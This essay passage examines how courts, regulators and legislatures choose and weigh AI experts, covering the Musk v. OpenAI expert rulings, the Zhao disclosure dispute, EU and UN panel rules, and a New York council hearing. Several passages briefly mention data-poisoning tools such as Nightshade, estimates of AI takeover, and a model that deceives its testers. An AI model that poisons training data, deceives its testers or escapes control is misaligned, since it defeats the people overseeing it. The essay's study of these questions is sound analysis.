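Gonzalez Rogers found Russell qualified because he had studied AI for nearly fifty years and published extensively on it, including on its safety. None of her reasons depended on whether he had trained a frontier model. LeCun's remark about who builds AI would not have helped OpenAI's lawyers challenge Russell's qualifications.

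OpenAI argued that Russell's testimony was irrelevant because he had offered no opinion on the company's own safety practices. The judge disagreed, reasoning that general evidence about AI's power and risks could help the jury decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments. The committee's notes support her ruling, since they allow an expert to teach a jury general principles, such as how blood clots, without applying them to the case. An outsider can give this kind of testimony without access to a company's records.

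The judge's ruling on the third opinion is more debatable. The incentives of companies and governments are largely a question for economists and political scientists. She relied on Russell's long experience in AI, his work on safety policy and his part in founding the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. She also noted that he had cited evidence of massive private investment, which is a better reason because jurors could assess that evidence themselves. A stricter judge might have asked him to explain how he had learned about incentives from fifty years of computer science.

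She excluded the fourth opinion because of the probabilities. Musk's side had confirmed at the hearing that Russell did not adopt them as his own, and an expert may not simply pass on what other people have said outside court. She also found that, to the extent the opinion relied on unsupported probabilities, the danger of unfairly prejudicing the jury substantially outweighed its value as evidence. She did not find that the risk of catastrophe was small. Goldman sees the same flaw in counting a guru's followers.

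The same order dealt with a much more precise estimate, by Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, that Musk's contributions accounted for between 50 and 75 per cent of OpenAI's value. As much as $134 billion could have depended on the estimate. At the hearing, OpenAI's lawyers attacked his method as unscientific, and the judge pressed Musk's lawyers about his background. According to Local News Matters, she seemed persuaded when she heard that he had funded companies as a venture capitalist over ten years. In her order she noted that the defendants did not challenge his qualifications. She wrote that the issue was not whether she agreed with his method but whether it was unreliable or lacked sufficient facts, and she found that he had adequately explained the estimate. Wazzan's percentages may have been wrong, but he stood behind them and OpenAI could cross-examine him about his method.

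### Personal attacks and insiders' posts

Gonzalez Rogers also decided which personal facts about the witnesses the jury should hear. Musk wanted to exclude evidence about xAI, his AI company. She allowed much of it because his credibility and possible financial incentives were directly at issue. Microsoft wanted to exclude evidence of family litigation involving one of its experts, Jonathan Arnold, and she agreed that it had nothing to do with his qualifications or opinions. Both decisions fit the ordinary test for an ad hominem reply, which is whether the personal fact bears on how much to trust what the person says.

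Musk's lawyers wanted to use posts from May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive had explained why he left. The judge excluded them as hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court and offered to prove what it asserts. She also rejected the lawyers' argument that they had another use for the posts. But she allowed testimony from Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former members of OpenAI's board, about an article on AI regulation they had written for *The Economist*, because lawyers had been able to question them about it. Under the same approach, Jacob Coxon's posts would probably be excluded from a trial about Anthropic's conduct unless he came to court himself.

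### What the jury heard

On 30 April, before the jury came in that day, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo reopened the argument about catastrophe, saying that jurors should hear about risks that many experts accept. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that the judge refused to let Russell discuss extinction or catastrophe and said, "He can testify to the risks I've found credible." Her wording was looser than in her written order, where she had objected to how he supported the opinion. She also remarked that Musk was building a company in the same field despite these risks, and told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence."

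Russell testified soon afterwards. ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Musk's side paid him $5,000 an hour. He listed dangers including racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, and emotional attachments that lead some chatbot users into psychosis. He also said whichever company developed AGI first would have a very big advantage, and that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity.

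Musk could speak more freely about AI risk than his own expert could. He was explaining why he had founded OpenAI, so his fears were relevant whether or not they were justified. According to NTD, he said during the trial that AI could "kill everyone". He also predicted that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the next year. The jury therefore heard a layman raise an idea that the judge would not let a professor with nearly fifty years in the field discuss. Excluding an expert's opinion does not stop jurors from thinking about a subject, and it may leave them with a less careful account of it.

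The jury never had to decide what Russell's testimony was worth, because on 18 May its nine members unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Michigan Public (2026) reported that they deliberated for less than two hours. The jury was advisory, so the judge made the formal decision, and she agreed with the jurors. Fortune (2026) noted that they did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. The cut-off dates for Musk's three claims ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and he said he would appeal.

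### An expert who may not see the code

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a group of artists sued companies that make image generators over the use of the artists' work as training data. The artists chose Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, as an expert and wanted to show him the companies' source code and other highly confidential material. Both sides accepted that Zhao was qualified, but they disagreed about whether he could see this material.

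Zhao leads a project that protects artists from AI. One of its tools, Glaze, slightly changes a digital picture so that a model cannot accurately copy the artist's style. Another, Nightshade, alters images so that models trained on them make mistakes. A model trained on enough of them might produce a leather purse when asked for a cow. The companies said Zhao could use their secrets to attack their products more effectively.

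On 14 July 2025, Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the companies in the *Order Granting Defendants' Request Regarding Disclosure to Dr. Zhao* (2025). She weighed the harm that disclosure might cause against the artists' need for this particular expert, and the companies had to prove that the harm was greater.

The artists argued that Zhao, an academic living on grants, did not compete with the companies for customers. Cisneros answered that he was in "functional competition" with them, because his tools made their models less reliable. She accepted his statement that Glaze and Nightshade were essentially complete and that the companies' data would not help him develop them. But he had not agreed to stop making such tools while the case lasted. She called that a wholly legitimate choice and did not suggest that he would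 misuse anything on purpose. Tacit knowledge makes experts valuable, but here it counted against letting Zhao see the evidence, because Cisneros worried that he could not keep what he learned separate from the rest of his knowledge and might draw on it later without meaning to.

Cisneros then asked whether the artists could manage without Zhao, and concluded that he was qualified but not uniquely so. She accepted that few qualified people worked outside the companies' direct competitors. But hundreds of academics had written papers on image generation, and another court had just approved Zhao's former student Emily Wenger as an expert in a similar case against Google, over the company's objections.

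Judge William Orrick upheld her decision on 29 August in *Order Denying Relief from Pretrial Order of Magistrate Judge* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). He acknowledged that none of the earlier cases involved quite the same situation. He said Zhao could still testify as long as he did not see the confidential material, and the artists could ask for more time if they needed another expert.

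The ruling is reasonable if the artists can find another expert as good as Zhao. But people often learn how models fail by attacking them, so the same reasoning could exclude many of the best critics from the records they most need. Outside evaluators have a similar problem because they depend on companies for access. The order also gives the companies' lawyers no basis for telling a jury that Zhao isn't an expert. If they point out that he has not seen the code, the artists can fairly reply that the companies asked the judge to keep it from him.

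### The witness who prompted ChatGPT

Another copyright case includes a dispute about using AI rather than building it. Authors are suing the software company Databricks and its AI business Mosaic ML for allegedly training language models on their books. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the claims (Weld, 2026, *Judge Lets AI Copyright Claims Against Databricks Proceed*).

In a copyright case against AI companies, the authors who are suing want an expert to testify about whether a model memorised their works. *Mosaic Copyright Defendants* (Mealey's, 1 July 2026), a legal news report, says the companies object that the witness prompted ChatGPT and "parroted" its answers, which does not make him an expert because of the limitations of language models. This argument is awkward for companies that build such models, but it could be correct.

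Mealey's *Authors* (18 August 2026) describes a filing that is probably the authors' reply, though it does not name the case. In that filing, a group of authors say their witness is an expert in training and using language models and "easily passes the low bar" for admissibility. They defend his method, LLM-as-judge, in which one language model assesses the output of another.

The two sides are partly arguing about different steps of Rule 702. If the witness has trained language models, he may well be qualified regardless of how he used ChatGPT. If he has only typed questions into it, he is more like the witnesses in *Westbrook*, who could recognise a drug but not explain its chemistry. Whether ChatGPT can reliably detect memorised text is a question about his method. He could answer it by having people assess a sample of the same texts without seeing ChatGPT's verdicts, then reporting how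 often they disagreed with it. That would give the judge the error rate that *Daubert* recommends asking about. His experience training models would not be a substitute for this check.

The judge, Charles Breyer, appears not to have ruled on the witness yet. The cover of EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026) lists a 30 October hearing on whether to decide the case without a trial. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases, reports that the hearing has moved to 18 December.

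A ruling in a different case suggests how judges may approach such methods. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes and an assistant used a commercial AI tool to find relevant papers among the documents the defendants handed over. She disclosed this in her report, and the defendants asked for the prompts. On 18 May, Magistrate Judge Farrish ordered her side to provide them because the way she narrowed down the documents was part of her method, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The lawyer Kelly Twigger (2026) warned in a podcast that the order might not last, and the district judge appears to have put it on hold in June. The order's reasoning is still sound. Anyone who publicly reports that a model did something alarming, or failed at something easy, should also be ready to show the prompts.

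### What judges decide and what they leave open

A judge decides whether a witness may give a particular opinion in a particular case. Russell could testify about three things but not a fourth, and nobody had to decide whether he was reliable as a person. In public arguments, people usually accept or reject all of a speaker's opinions based on whether they admire or distrust him.

The side that offers an expert in court must show that the testimony is good enough to be admitted, and the other side can then question the expert under oath. If an engineer cannot explain why he is confident, his side cannot use his testimony, whereas on social media he can ignore a request to explain.

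Judges decide whether experts may testify, not which expert is right. The committee expects them to admit experts who contradict each other, provided that each has used a reliable method, and it found that judges rarely reject experts. It also saw merit in not using the word "expert" in front of the jury, so that the court does not seem to endorse a witness. Calling Russell qualified therefore did not mean that his view of AI was right, and a judge who lets a company's engineer testify has not found that the company's model is safe.

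A member of the public can use evidence that a judge must keep from jurors. A newspaper reader can give a former employee's posts a little weight, look for confirmation, and change her mind next month. She can also learn from people who would never qualify as experts. If a schoolteacher finds a statistical mistake in a company's safety report, the reader can check it, but a court would probably want a statistician to explain it to the jury. Rule 702 suits trials, where twelve or fewer strangers must reach a verdict within weeks. In a public debate, the same rule would exclude many people who had a good argument but no credentials.

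Courts can also put off questions that others must answer. Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that a federal court might one day hold a trial about the dangers of AI, but that Musk's case was not that trial. Legislators voting on a bill to license frontier models have to consider the chance of catastrophe, even though a judge might not admit the available estimates as evidence.

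## Choosing people for official panels and hearings

Legislators rely on advisers and witnesses to help them judge AI bills, and whoever picks these people must weigh recent experience against independence. An engineer who left a frontier company last month knows how it tests its models, but she may still own its shares or hope to go back. A professor who has never taken industry money may never have seen an unreleased model.

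Waiting for the engineer's ties to weaken doesn't solve the problem, because her knowledge goes out of date in the meantime. Melissa Scott, Philadelphia's chief information officer, told a city hearing in 2025 that anyone who claimed to be an AI expert "would be lying", since AI could be different three months later. PhillyVoice's *City Council committee holds first hearing on artificial intelligence use in Philadelphia* (2025) reports that she and a colleague could not answer several questions about the city's use of AI. Scott was exaggerating, because some knowledge, such as of statistics or of how companies behave near a deadline, stays useful for years. But someone who stopped training models in 2023 has no first-hand knowledge of how companies supervise hundreds of AI agents at once.

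### What three official bodies ask for

The European Union's scientific panel advises the officials who enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Under Article 68 of the Act, panel members must have up-to-date scientific or technical expertise in AI and be independent of anyone who develops AI systems or models. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) also required applicants to have a doctorate or equivalent experience, "proven scientific impact" on AI research or the study of AI's effects, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as testing models, assessing risks, protecting models from theft or measuring the computing power used in training.

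Training frontier models is not one of the eight areas, though adjusting a model to make it safer counts under another heading. Experience building models can therefore help an applicant qualify, but it is not required. An engineer whose employer kept all her work secret might even struggle to prove her scientific impact.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) excludes anyone who works for a provider during the two-year term, or who has a contract with one that could affect their independence. The call mentioned any contractual relationship, whether or not it could affect independence. The regulation's wording is better because the call, read literally, would exclude everyone who pays for a chatbot.

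Former employees can apply as soon as they leave. They must declare their jobs, advisory work and research funding from the past five years, any holding of more than €10,000 in a company with an interest in the panel's work, and the relevant interests of their spouse, children and parents. A declared interest does not automatically disqualify anyone. If the Commission finds a conflict, it can reject the applicant, or appoint them but exclude them from certain meetings and votes. It publishes the declarations of everyone it appoints.

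The United Nations and the governments behind the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence on AI risks, made different choices.

| | EU scientific panel | UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | A doctorate or equivalent experience, and scientific impact | Outstanding expertise in AI or a related field | The chair chooses the writers; governments nominate an advisory panel |
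| Building experience | Counts, but is not necessary | Counts, but is not necessary | Counts, but is not necessary |
| Current company staff | Cannot be members | Can be members, with at most two people from any organisation | Can comment on drafts |
| Interests | Public declarations covering five years | Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts | The report names each contributor's institution |
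| Who serves | 60 people, mostly academics | 40 people from many professions | More than 100 contributors, led by Yoshua Bengio |

The UN General Assembly created its panel in August 2025 and appointed the members the following February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The members include Wang Jian, who founded the cloud-computing business of the Chinese company Alibaba, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Alibaba trains its own models, so the EU would not admit anyone who still worked there to its own panel. The UN's rules give its panel more direct knowledge of the industry, but readers of its reports have to check more carefully who wrote what.

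The International AI Safety Report depends heavily on its chair, Yoshua Bengio. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have commented on drafts, but the writers decide what to print. Readers who think Bengio exaggerates the danger may suspect that he chooses writers who agree with him, and could test this by looking for well-known sceptics among the contributors. Bengio also sits on the EU panel, so a legislator should not count the panel and the report as two fully independent sources when they reach the same conclusion.

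The European Commission appointed the EU panel on 1 June 2026. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge. According to the Commission, most of the members are academics, and the others come from independent research, civil society and organisations linked to the public sector. One member, Jacob Hilton, used to be a researcher at OpenAI, so the rules allow former staff of frontier companies to join. Current company staff can instead join the Advisory Forum, a separate body described in the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

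A panel without current insiders can still get inside information if it has the power to ask for it. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that one member, with the support of at least a third of the panel, can ask the Commission to demand documents from a company. On a panel of 60, at least 20 members have to support the request, and the Commission's AI Office can still refuse it.

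### Who testified in New York

Appointing a panel takes months, so legislators often hold a hearing instead. On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council, which was considering ten bills on AI, questioned company staff and former employees. The council had called Sam Altman and the heads of other AI companies (Gioino, 2026, *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*). The companies sent other people, and three companies agreed to send anyone only after the council's speaker, Julie Menin, warned of subpoenas. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, however, wrote in reply to its subpoena that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend, and Menin said she would go to court (CBS News, *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*).

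The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* lists the company witnesses' jobs. OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy staff. Only Anthropic sent someone who tests models. Its witness, Logan Graham, heads the team that looks for dangerous abilities in them.

Menin asked all four to quantify the risk in the worst case. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent because none was acceptable. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Menin called this "flippant at best". But "I don't know" was a reasonable answer, since nobody has had the feedback that would make such an estimate reliable. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in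 three, but the council had no way to check that figure.

Dwyer also said that companies should not train a model unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. A council member could have used this to ask whether OpenAI had written such a case for its newest model, and whether the council could read it.

Other questions went to people who couldn't answer them. When lawmakers asked about OpenAI's dismissal of researchers, Dwyer said she had not been involved and did not know whether they had lost their jobs for sharing information, Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. OpenAI would have found the question harder to avoid if the council had sent it in advance and asked for a witness who knew the answer.

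| Witness | What they could answer from their own work | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy staff, such as Dwyer | Which rules the company supports and what it has promised | How a particular safety test went |
| A company tester, such as Graham | What his team looked for and how long it had | Whether rival companies test as carefully |
| A builder who has just left, such as Jacob Coxon | How staff work and what they worry about | Whether other countries would join a slowdown |
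| An employee who left earlier, such as Daniel Kokotajlo | How OpenAI made decisions until 2024 | What went wrong there in 2026 |
| City officials | Whether they have the staff to enforce a law | How companies train models |

Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, describes both firsthand and secondhand testimony from the former employees. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. He had been well placed to see this. Turner said that he had sent the head of Google DeepMind 25 pages of proposed terms and oversight measures for a contract with the Pentagon, and that Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. The council could ask Google's own witness about this. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI took days to discover what its agents had done in July, but he had left two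 years earlier and was relying on reports that council members could read for themselves.

Former employees are most useful when they contradict an assurance with details. At a US Senate hearing in September 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal recalled that OpenAI's Sam Altman had once promised him safeguards in his office. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, Blumenthal told the witnesses he wanted to hear from them because they "saw firsthand" how the companies dealt with safety. One witness, William Saunders, had resigned from OpenAI that February. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* reports his testimony that for long periods, weaknesses in the company's security would have let employees steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. A senator could ask OpenAI for its security records to check that claim, but no record could settle whether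 Saunders was right that AGI could plausibly arrive within three years.

### What goes wrong without experience

Officials who have never worked with AI sometimes write rules that nobody can follow. In 2021 the European Commission proposed that the data used to train high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, should be "free of errors and complete". Anyone who has prepared a large data set could have told them this was impossible. The law the EU eventually passed requires this only "to the best extent possible".

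The US Chamber of Commerce makes a related complaint about the New York bills. Tomkowitz (2026) wrote on its behalf, in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, that several would make companies comply with standards that do not exist yet. The Chamber represents businesses that would have to pay for compliance, but a council member can check the claim by looking for the standards in the bills.

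Inexperienced officials may also believe whatever a seller tells them. Many schools bought security scanners from Evolv, a company that said its scanners used AI to tell weapons from harmless objects. In 2022, a student at a school in New York State stabbed another with a knife that a scanner had missed. Two years later, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of misleading its customers, and the company settled. Someone used to testing security equipment, even without knowing how to build a scanner, would have tried walking through one with a knife before the schools signed.

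Good advice is not enough if officials can ignore it. In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions, and reporters found that it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal there. State senator Kristen Gonzalez told the council that the city had gone ahead despite experts' warnings about such tools, and she called the launch "a major error" (Gonzalez 2024). Giving an adviser the power to delay the launch until the chatbot passed a test would have done more good than another warning.

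### What goes wrong when the industry supplies the experts

Experts who work for companies may remove whatever their employers dislike if they make up most of a panel. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to write ethical guidelines for AI, many of them from industry. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, helped to draft a list of "red lines", meaning uses that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons that kill. He later wrote that industry representatives had insisted on removing the phrase, and that the published guidelines mentioned only "critical concerns". His account may be one-sided, because he lost the argument. Company staff also did not all take the same side, since the colleague who drafted the list with him worked for an online retailer. The AI Act later banned some forms of social scoring, which had been on the list. Still, a panel with fewer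 company employees would probably have kept the phrase "red lines".

A strict demand for experience also leaves very few candidates, and the same people end up doing several jobs. Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the EU panel, co-founded Apollo Research, one of the organisations sending evaluators into OpenAI. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI may not count as a contract with him personally, but it is still an interest he should declare. In October the EU panel held a special meeting on losses of control. If it meets again to discuss OpenAI's safeguards, the Commission may have to either ask him to stay out, which would lose it one of the members who knows most about them, or let him advise on a company his organisation wants to keep working with.

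Officials also ask company experts questions outside their expertise. Altman had told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". At the New York hearing, Menin asked the company witnesses why the public should accept that trade-off. Dwyer replied that some risks were clearly unacceptable but that it was important to get the technology to as many people as possible. Her answer was bound to be vague, because working at OpenAI does not teach anyone how much harm New Yorkers should accept. The 51 council members had better standing to answer, since New Yorkers had elected them.

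### Seven seats for one question

One of the New York bills would require an independent check of some AI systems before companies could deploy them in the city. Suppose the council appoints seven people to advise only on whether an outside tester could check a new frontier model well enough in 60 days to justify making the check compulsory.

| Seat | What this person supplies | Likely conflict, and what the council does about it |
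|---|---|---|
| An engineer who left a frontier company within the past two years | What companies test before a release, and what they skip when time is short | Shares and friendships: she sells the shares and takes no part in conclusions about her old employer |
| A tester from a university | What 60 days of testing can find | Compulsory checks would create work for testers: her laboratory agrees not to bid for any for three years |
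| A statistician | How many times to repeat each test | Research grants from AI companies: he declares them and accepts no new ones |
| A hospital manager who uses AI from several suppliers | What a 60-day delay would cost patients and staff | Discounts from suppliers: she declares them |
| A former regulator of medical devices | How companies behave when they need approval to sell | Consulting for companies that want approval: he gives it up while he serves |
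| A lawyer who knows the city's powers | Whether the city can impose the check, and on which models | Clients in the industry: she takes none while she serves |
| A caseworker who helps people to claim benefits | Which mistakes people cannot easily undo | Her charity campaigns on AI: she declares this |

Only one of the seven has built a frontier model. The tester could probably explain most of what the engineer knows about testing, but not what happens inside a company in the week before a release. The two can also check each other's claims. If the engineer says that 60 days is plenty, the tester can ask which faults the engineer's old company found after 60 days.

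The statistician may matter more than either of the other two. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If each run takes an hour, doing them one at a time would take 125 days, so the tester can finish within 60 days only by doing several at once. The engineer can say whether a company's computers would allow that.

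A caseworker has a seat on a panel because people who live with a system's mistakes know things its makers don't. At a January hearing on AI, the New York State Senate (2026) heard first from labour representatives, in a session on harms that had already happened.

Nobody on the panel currently works for an AI company. Employees of these companies can give evidence in public and answer written questions, and the panel publishes any questions they refuse to answer. When the panel discusses the engineer's former employer, she explains how its tests work and then leaves before the others evaluate them. If she cannot sell her shares because the company is not yet publicly traded, the council should hear her as a witness and give the seat to someone else.

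The panel should also name in its report the member who supplied the evidence for each finding, and publish any disagreement. If the engineer and the tester disagree about whether 60 days is enough, a council member will learn more from their reasons than from a five-to-two vote in which the caseworker and the lawyer had to guess.

The council, not the panel, should decide how much risk the city accepts and whether a check is worth the delay. The panel can tell the council that a 60-day check would probably catch a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs but would often miss one that appears once in 100,000. It can also tell the council what the delay would cost.

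If the council instead wanted to find out why a particular model had deceived its testers, it would want three or four people from different companies who had recently built models, and a hospital manager would be of little help.
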